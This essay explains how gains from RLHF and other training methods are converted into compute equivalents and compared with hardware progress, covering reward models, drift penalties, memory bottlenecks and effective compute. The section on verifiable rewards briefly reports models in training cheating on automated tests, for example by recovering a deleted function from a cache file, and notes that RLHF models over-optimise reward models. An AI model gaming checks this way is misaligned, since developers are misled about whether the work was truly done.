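# Comparing progress in RLHF and other training methods with faster hardware

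## Training compute, human feedback and the comparison between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they would choose, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT in 2022, and most large AI developers have used some version of it since. RLHF is one of many improvements made to training methods over the years. During that time, the chips used for training have also become faster and cheaper, and developers have spent far more money on them.

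People who forecast AI progress want to put all of this on one scale, usually computing. On that scale, a method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computing is equivalent to a computer that costs a tenth as much. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a reduction in the computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, thanks to better algorithms or data. On a graph of capability against computing, a better method moves the curve to the left by some factor, which forecasters call a compute-equivalent gain. They multiply the computing a developer actually used by this factor and call the result "effective compute". Epoch AI concedes that the graph is too simple, because it shows the two curves as parallel, which would make the factor the same for small and large training runs.

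### Counting compute and paying for it

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a standard approximation is

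training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Many recent models are not dense, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

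*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the training compute of record-setting systems rose from about 10⁵ FLOP to 3 × 10¹⁴ between 1952 and 2009, and from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁴ between 2016 and 2022. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports figures from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

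Money enters through an identity:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Developers often rent chips by the hour, so the last term depends on how fast a chip is, how busy the developer keeps it and what an hour costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that rearranges to

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per hour

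Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Denain and Wu take Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assume a rental price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour and a utilisation of 25%, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the model in the example above costs about $135,000 to train. A chip ten times as fast, at the same price and utilisation, cuts the cost to $13,500, and so does a method that needs only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP on the old chip. The two improvements have the same effect on cost, and the whole comparison between methods and hardware is based on this calculation.

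Utilisation varies with the kind of training, which matters for RLHF. For predicting text, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35. For reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating answers, they assume a lower range of 0.05 to 0.20 in the body of the article and 0.01 to 0.10 in its appendix. With either range, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on text prediction on the same chip.

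The identity also covers only the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, estimates that developing a recipe for the later stages of training takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. A better method can thus appear in the identity to have needed no extra compute, even when finding it took a great deal.

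### Pre-training and the scaling law

Training starts with pre-training, the stage in which a model reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict each next token. It produces what researchers call a base model. They measure its errors with a number called the loss, which falls as predictions improve, and they have found that the loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. In its simplest form it reads

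L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the gap between L and E by about 11%. If a better method lowers the loss by as much as ten times the compute would, a forecaster can account for it by replacing C with 10 × C.

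The conversion has firm support for pre-training but not for RLHF. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss measures how well the raw model compresses text and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two copies of one base model, one with RLHF and one without, therefore have the same pre-training loss by definition. Expressing the difference between them as a multiple of compute requires another measure of performance, such as a benchmark score or the choices of human judges.

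### From base model to assistant

The difference between a base model and one that has gone through the later stages of training can be large. Lambert prompted the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then ran on into executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped. The base model also gave the right answer, but it kept going because it had learned to continue documents, which can go on in many ways.

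Post-training is all training after pre-training. OpenAI set the classic three-stage pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. This early recipe used about 10,000 pairs, and people wrote most of the answers. The model again learns by predicting the next token, but developers usually count only the errors on the answer, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. Each example teaches the model one particular answer, token by token.

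The next stage trains the reward model, and here human judgement comes in as a choice. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r, for any answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

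Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the pairs. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Because the scores have no natural zero, a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's reward. Results are usually reported as a win rate, which is also relative: it is the share of comparisons that one model wins against a stated opponent. A win rate of 70% shows which model people prefer, but not how many FLOP the difference is equivalent to.

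In the last stage the language model itself changes. It writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and a language model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the penalty for each single answer, so that the quantity to maximise is

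r(x, y) − β × [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model assigned to it. Suppose the model has become ten times as likely to write some answer as it was at the start. The difference of the logarithms is then 2.3, and the answer loses 2.3 × β from its score. Averaged over the model's answers, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one gives it more room to pursue reward.

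*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind project, keeps the preference formula but measures the model's drift from a moving average of its own earlier parameters, so the reference point changes slowly as the model trains.

### Rewards that a program can check

RLHF suits questions that have no single correct answer. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge clarity, accuracy and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. If the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can check the response for 77. A program or an answer key replaces the reward model and typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For code, the program runs a set of tests.

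Developers can produce such problems in bulk. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code-editor company Cursor, describes one technique in which an AI agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the existing tests check whether it has succeeded. Models can cheat even on checkable problems. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Still, Lambert reports that rewards of this sort are less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model, and many developers have dropped the drift penalty when they use them.

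Much of the recent, rapid growth in post-training has come from this method. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the scaling up of pre-training to 2018–2023, when OpenAI increased it by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a massive shift to reinforcement learning since. Post-training still took only about 5% of the compute for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards popular in January 2025. By Lambert's count, it used 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and 2.8 million of pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that, for a later coding model, the company scaled reinforcement learning up by a further factor of 20 on the same base model, and that post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training. In the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open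 Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources now needed for complete post-training at the frontier with those needed for pre-training at the start of 2023.

A total in FLOP counts an operation the same in every stage of training, but the stages turn compute into capability at different rates, as Epoch AI notes in an article on AI policies that rely on compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Epoch AI attributes this to the high returns to post-training, which had until then been a small part of the total and took little compute to scale up. Those returns came largely from training for reasoning, so it would be a mistake to count them as gains from human feedback.

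### Three questions in one comparison

When somebody writes that RLHF is "worth" a certain amount of compute, the number may be an answer to any of three questions.

Researchers measure the benefit of RLHF by applying it to one copy of a base model and estimating how much more compute a model without RLHF would need to perform as well. InstructGPT is the usual evidence, because people preferred a small version of it to a far larger model without RLHF. This comparison gives a single factor for the benefit of using RLHF, but does not show how quickly RLHF has improved over time.

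How fast RLHF becomes more efficient is a separate question, because it compares one version of RLHF with another. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 human choices to match the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000, although a large model stood in for the humans in their experiments. Needing fewer choices reduces the cost of human labour, which is unrelated to FLOP per dollar.

Forecasters mostly need to know how fast training methods improve in general. Epoch AI's post on software progress estimates that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. According to the post, no existing estimate fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute that stage takes. The best-known rates of progress are therefore little evidence of whether RLHF is improving quickly or slowly.

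Confusing these questions leads to errors. Suppose that RLHF is worth a factor of 100 and that every leading model since 2022 has had it. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 both benefit from that factor, so RLHF explains none of the progress between them unless the factor has grown. A forecaster who spreads the 100 over four years gets a little over 3× a year, and will project that rate into later years without evidence of any further gain. Someone who works only from pre-training loss makes the opposite error and misses the gain from RLHF even in the year it was introduced.

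## What cheaper and faster hardware does for an RLHF run

Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance of AI chips per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the same figure.

To make this estimate, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what companies paid for them, so the most popular chips count the most. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so the trend would have seemed at that point to have nearly stopped. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

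Estimates that cover a longer period are lower. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 30% a year for leading chips. The estimates also differ in what they count as the price. The 49% figure uses the price of the chip alone, while another Epoch AI series includes each chip's share of the server price. In a five-year forecast, 49% a year compounds to a factor of 7.3 and 32% to a factor of 4.

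### Transistors, special circuits, shorter numbers and prices

Part of the gain comes from fitting more transistors on a chip. In a study of chips released up to 2023, Epoch AI found that peak speed on ordinary 32-bit numbers had doubled every 2.3 years for nearly two decades, about the pace of Moore's law. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found the same pace for 16-bit numbers.

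Designers have also added circuits that do little except multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the work in a neural network. Nvidia calls these circuits tensor cores. On average, the chips in Epoch AI's study ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. On the older trend, an eightfold speedup takes three doublings, or about seven years.

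Part of that speedup comes from using shorter numbers. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 16 accounts for a factor of about 2 out of the 8, and tensor cores and related design changes account for the remaining factor of 4. Developers can't keep shortening numbers indefinitely. They have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI judges that they had taken most of the easy gains by 2025.

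The 49% trend leaves out the benefit of shorter numbers, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 operations a second at 16 bits or 2,000 at 8 bits scores 16,000 either way. A developer who moves a training run from 16 bits to 8 can therefore gain up to a factor of 2 on top of the trend, but only once.

The price of the same chip can also change over time. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on that chip bought 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI bases this on what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's profit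 margin. A company that rents Google's chips would not get all of that advantage.

Much of an RLHF run depends on the chip's memory, which has recently pushed costs up. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, and reports that demand for high-bandwidth memory raised its price sharply in early 2026. The 49% trend covers only the period before that rise.

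### Why peak speed overstates the gain

All these trends use the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Real training runs reach between 20% and 70% of it, according to Epoch AI's study of chips up to 2023, and Denain and Wu assume less than that for reinforcement learning. If a developer gets 30% of the peak from both an old chip and a new one, the real speedup still matches the specified one. Peak speed overstates the gain when utilisation falls from one generation to the next, which tends to happen when the rest of the chip improves more slowly than its arithmetic speed.

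Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its main memory and its arithmetic units, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the same study, bandwidth doubled about every 4 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic becomes 11 times as fast over eight years and memory 4 times as fast. A job that spends its time waiting for data would therefore run only 4 times as fast.

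Communication between chips can hold back a run in the same way. Google trained its PaLM model on 6,144 chips, which had to exchange results throughout. PCI Express, the standard connection inside a server, went from 32 gigabytes a second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. That is a 4-fold increase, while arithmetic speed, growing at its usual rate, increased about 37-fold. Manufacturers have responded with faster links of their own, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which gives each H100 chip 900 gigabytes a second, 7 times the PCI Express figure, but only to nearby chips.

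The most recent evidence, however, suggests that for some work, peak arithmetic now understates how much the hardware has improved. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips for inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) using an index that covers memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with chip sales and finds that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These are totals for all chips, so they do not show how much capacity a dollar buys.

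### A new chip at each stage of the run

In the reinforcement learning stage, writing answers, scoring them and updating the model put very different demands on a chip.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. A dense model with 10 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, occupies 20 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes about 6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which the chip can do in 0.02 milliseconds. If the chip generates only one answer at a time, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would make no noticeable difference.

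The remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. For this model, reading and arithmetic take equally long at about 300 answers. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* uses an imbalance of about 1,000 to 1, and concludes that a company serving a large model needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to keep its chips reasonably busy. An RLHF developer need not wait for users, because thousands of training prompts are ready from the start.

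Two things keep the batches smaller than that. First, the chip stores a record of every earlier token in an answer, known as the key-value cache, and has to read it again for each new token. The answers in a batch share the parameters, but each needs its own cache, so long answers fill the memory and take up bandwidth. Second, answers vary in length. As the short ones finish, the batch shrinks, and each step for the last few long answers takes nearly as long as a step for a much larger batch.

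When the parameters are updated, the answers already exist in full, so the chip can process all their tokens together. For 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the update takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 300,000 = 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 18 seconds at the H100's peak speed. Reading the parameters takes milliseconds, so arithmetic limits this step, and a chip with faster arithmetic shortens it almost in proportion. The same is true of scoring, where the reward model processes each finished answer in one pass.

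Generating those 300 answers takes a third as much arithmetic as the update. If the chip could generate them all at once, it would need 1,000 steps of 6 milliseconds each, or 6 seconds. If it has room for only 30 at a time, it has to run the 1,000 steps for each of ten batches, which takes 60 seconds, more than three times as long as the update.

After each update, the chips that generate answers need the new parameters. Sending 20 gigabytes takes about 0.02 seconds over NVLink and 0.16 seconds over PCI Express, which is hardly noticeable. A model with a trillion parameters requires sending 100 times as much data, and it must be split across many chips that exchange results for every token they generate.

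Faster chips don't speed up the human judgements, which come before all this. If labelers spent two minutes on each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the comparisons would take 1,100 hours on any hardware. A developer can reduce that time by getting more information from each judgement, but this is an improvement in method rather than hardware.

### How much faster the run becomes

A hypothetical RLHF run takes 100 hours: 70 for generation, 20 for updates, and 10 for loading data, moving parameters and waiting. The developer switches to chips with 3 times the arithmetic throughput and 1.5 times the memory bandwidth. In this example, bandwidth alone limits generation, arithmetic alone limits updates, and the other 10 hours don't change.

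| Part of the run | Hours before | Speed-up | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 70 | 1.5× | 46.7 |
| Updates | 20 | 3× | 6.7 |
| Everything else | 10 | none | 10.0 |
| Whole run | 100 | 1.6× | 63.3 |

As a formula, with the shares of time on top and the speed-ups underneath,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ 1.5 + 0.2 ÷ 3 + 0.1) ≈ 1.58

The new chip is rated at 3 times the speed of the old one, but the run is only about 1.6 times as fast. Faster arithmetic would add little, since even with infinitely fast arithmetic and the same bandwidth, the run would still take 56.7 hours, a speed-up of 1.76. A chip with the two numbers swapped, 1.5 times the arithmetic speed and 3 times the bandwidth, would finish in 46.7 hours, a speed-up of 2.1, although its peak speed is half the new chip's.

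The speedup also depends on batch size. If the batches were large enough for arithmetic to limit half of the generation time, the first new chip would make the run 1.9 times as fast. Including labelling time lowers the speedup. With two weeks of human comparisons before one week of computing, the project shrinks from 21 days to about 18.4, which is 1.14 times as fast.

Suppose next that the new chip costs twice as much per hour. Its peak performance per dollar is 1.5 times as high, which a forecaster would record as progress. But the RLHF run costs 27% more than before, because the developer pays twice the hourly price for 63% as many hours. A pre-training run that spends 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on work the new chip does not speed up becomes 2.5 times as fast and costs 20% less. A single figure for hardware progress therefore cannot be right for both runs.

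### Software that acts like better hardware

Engineers can speed up a run without new chips and without changing what the model learns. One well-known example is FlashAttention, which reorganises attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the others) so that the chip moves less data to and from its main memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from 2026, reports that the original version made some training setups 3 times as fast and sped up others by less. It also mentions a 9% gain in 2024 from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library many developers use for training.

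Improvements of this kind save time and money, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of FLOP. In the cost formula from the previous section, they appear as higher utilisation. Sometimes they even increase the number of FLOP. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Work on rejected tokens is wasted, but the large model's parameters have to be read less often. The method uses otherwise idle arithmetic capacity to save scarce memory bandwidth.

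Asynchronous generation reduces the time chips spend idle. In a simple RLHF setup, chips that finish early wait until the last answer in the batch is complete. If most answers take one minute and a few take three, much of the hardware is idle for two minutes in every round. An asynchronous system lets chips start on new answers while others update the model. But some answers then come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained. If the current version learns less from these answers, the run needs more of them, which loses part of the time saved. The technique therefore changes both how busy the chips are and how well the training works, so a forecaster cannot attribute all of its effect to either one.

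Changes to the model's design can also be hard to separate from hardware progress. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, shrinks the key-value cache but lowers quality somewhat, and later designs recovered most of the loss. This usually counts as progress in methods, but its main effect is to relieve a shortage of memory, which a chip with more memory would also have done.

Gains from systems software are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot have fewer than 1 bit. The essay's guess is that, on fixed hardware, such work could yield a factor of 20 over a careless first version and perhaps 3 over one that engineers have already improved for some months. The work then starts again when new chips arrive. Much of it only keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger, so from outside it can look as if only the hardware has improved.

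A forecast can easily count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The connections between the chips become congested, and utilisation drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but a forecaster who has already counted all the new chips at 60% utilisation would double-count the gain by also multiplying by 1.5.

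Faster hardware can reduce the chip-hours a training run needs without reducing its compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, using 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, or about 3.6 million chip-hours. The V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so utilisation was about 20%. On H100s at 40% utilisation, the same run would still take 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP but only about 220,000 chip-hours, 16 times fewer. The H100's higher peak contributes a factor of 8 and the better utilisation a factor of 2.

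A hypothetical training method that reached GPT-3's level with a hundredth of the FLOP would cut compute 100-fold. If utilisation also doubled, the run would need 200 times fewer chip-hours than the old method on H100s, and 1,600 times fewer than the old method on the original V100s. Only the factor of 100 belongs in a calculation of effective compute. The FLOP that developers report already reflect their utilisation and their chips, so multiplying those FLOP by 200 would count the better utilisation twice.

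In real cases, it is harder to separate the gains from hardware from other gains. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a split of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from systems software and 8× from better data. Its author, who has no experience of training language models, offers this only as one plausible division. The factor of 6 assumes that hardware improved by 30% a year for seven years. At 49% a year it would be 16, leaving a factor of 37 instead of 100 for the other three sources combined.

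## How a better method is converted into a multiple of compute

The suggested split of nanochat's 600-fold saving multiplies a factor for learning algorithms by a factor for hardware, which only makes sense if both are in the same unit. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, but the benefit of a better method has to be converted into compute. The conversion compares two training runs, one of which is usually never run.

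### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the usual procedure. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, whose benefits appear on different tests in different units. They chose training compute as the common unit and calculated the gain in four steps:

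1. Train a model with compute C without the improvement, and measure its performance, p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the new method reaches performance p* with C = 10²² FLOP and the old method needs 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach it, the gain is 5. All the runs should be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer splits compute between model size and amount of text in the way that gives the best performance. Otherwise the gain partly reflects a poor split.

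Step 3 is the difficult one, because developers rarely train a larger model just for the comparison. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. Sometimes they found a small model with the improvement that beat a larger one without it. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained as a verifier, picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the improvement was worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

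In other cases they read C′ off a fitted curve. One of these involved human feedback. People had marked each step of many maths solutions as right or wrong, and a verifier trained on their marks raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over one trained only on final answers. A model with about 200 times the pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the compute needed for 8 points is

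200^(8 ÷ 20) ≈ 8

so the gain is about 8. Such fits can also go badly wrong. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text, the same approach gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of the Minerva figures implausibly high.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function, f(C), which satisfies

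performance of the new method with C ÷ f(C) = performance of the old method with C

at every C for which a match exists. If f(10²²) = 5, the new method needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match an old-method run of 10²². They reserve the word "multiplier" for the value of the function at one particular amount of compute, which is all that a single experiment can provide.

### Effective compute

If a model is trained with compute C, and the old method would have needed C′ to reach the same performance, the new method is worth a factor of C′ ÷ C and the model's effective compute is C′. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods worth a factor of 20, has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This figure is meaningful only if the forecaster specifies the old method.

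If the gain has the same value, m, at every scale, methods and hardware enter the cost identity in the same way:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × m

Doubling any of the three terms doubles the result. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses this relationship to set the cost of a unit of effective computing capacity at 1 ÷ (H × S). H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S is the number of effective FLOP that each real FLOP is worth.

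Even in this model, better methods immediately make all existing chips more useful, while better hardware affects only the chips that companies buy from then on. Suppose a company owns chips that supply 100 units of compute a year and is about to buy another 100 units. If performance per dollar doubles before the purchase, the same spending brings the company's total to 300 units. If its methods become twice as efficient instead, it has 200 real units, equivalent to 400 effective units.

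### Progress as a residual

Forecasters seldom know which methods went into a commercial model, so they usually infer the gain indirectly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to the way economists measure productivity. If a country's output grows by 3% and additional workers and machines account for 2 percentage points, economists attribute the remaining point to productivity. They call it the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. The equivalent formula for AI is

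capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. The formula needs a scale on which capability would rise in proportion to compute if methods stood still. If capability on that scale rises 12-fold while compute rises 4-fold, A must have tripled.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to published models. It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one capability number per model and assumes that

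capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b covers everything else. The paper estimates k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. It then holds k fixed and treats any rise in b as progress in methods. Getting the same capability gain from compute alone would require multiplying compute by exp(rise in b ÷ k).

The compute multiple depends heavily on k. For three generations of Meta's Llama models, the estimates of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, so a rise of 0.3 in b is equivalent to 5.3, 4.5 or 12 times as much compute. The paper's fit to all models together, regardless of recipe, gives a k of 0.22, which lowers the multiple to 3.9. That fit overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

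*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes a related problem. AI labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, perhaps in small experiments. If the labs with the best algorithms also train the largest models, it is hard to tell from a statistical fit how much of the models' performance comes from algorithms and how much from compute.

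A residual also includes the effects of anything the formula leaves out. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) acknowledges that the fall in compute requirements it measures comes from better data as well as better algorithms. Economists have the same problem with the Solow residual, which includes unmeasured changes in the quality of workers or machines.

### When a method is interchangeable with a chip

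A chip with twice the FLOP per dollar halves the cost of any training run, leaving aside bottlenecks such as memory bandwidth. A better method is equivalent to such a chip only if its compute multiplier is the same on every task, against every baseline and at every scale, and can be multiplied by those of other improvements to get their combined effect. Few improvements meet all of these conditions.

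Multipliers differ most obviously between tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate a multiplier of more than 20 on tests of maths and factual knowledge for Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. They found no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. For InstructGPT, their estimates range from over 3,900 on following instructions to no gain on many standard language benchmarks. More pre-training compute, by contrast, usually improves performance on a wide range of tasks.

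A multiplier depends partly on how much the old method benefits from extra compute, so the choice of baseline matters. If the old method benefits little, C′ is very large even when the improvement is modest. Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 9 on a maths test from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. They used results from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. When they used models that were probably better trained, and tests that were mostly less mathematical, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used the prompting, so the estimate was meaningless.

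The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers, the design behind today's language models, that use only some of their parameters on each token. They assume that this gives a constant factor of 2 over dense Transformers. The multiplier therefore stays at 2 when dense Transformers are the baseline, but it grows by about 63% a year for the same models when the baseline is the LSTM, an older design that benefits less from extra compute.

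Hardware gains multiply, so if one change doubles a chip's speed and another triples it, the chip becomes six times as fast. To see whether methods behave this way, Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017. Multiplying the individually measured gains gave a factor of 3.55, but the four together gave only 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 but the actual gain was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably work worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution. Davidson and colleagues suspect that post-training techniques aimed at the same task also have diminishing returns, but they had too little data to check.

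A compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model. The maths verifier had a gain of more than 26, but answering a question with it took about 200 times as much compute, because the model had to write 100 solutions and the verifier had to read them all. A chip with 26 times the FLOP per dollar would make both training and running the model cheaper.

### A multiplier that grows with scale

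The condition that fails with the largest numerical consequences is constancy across scales, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove, is C^(−0.05) under an old method and C^(−0.06) under a new one. To find f(C), set the two losses equal:

(C ÷ f(C))^(−0.06) = C^(−0.05)

Raising both sides to the power −1 ÷ 0.06 gives C ÷ f(C) = C^(5/6), and therefore

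f(C) = C^(1/6)

The multiplier is 1,000 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 10,000 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who measured it in a small experiment and applied it to a large run would underestimate it by a factor of 10. The difference between the exponents is plausible, since Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer.

A method can also have a constant multiplier. If the new method keeps the old exponent but lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale, then

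f(C) = (1 ÷ 0.9)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 8.2

whatever the value of C. On a logarithmic graph the two curves are parallel, and in pre-training the method is worth the same as a chip with 8.2 times the FLOP per dollar. One experiment is enough to measure a gain of this kind, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, whereas a gain that varies with scale requires experiments at many scales.

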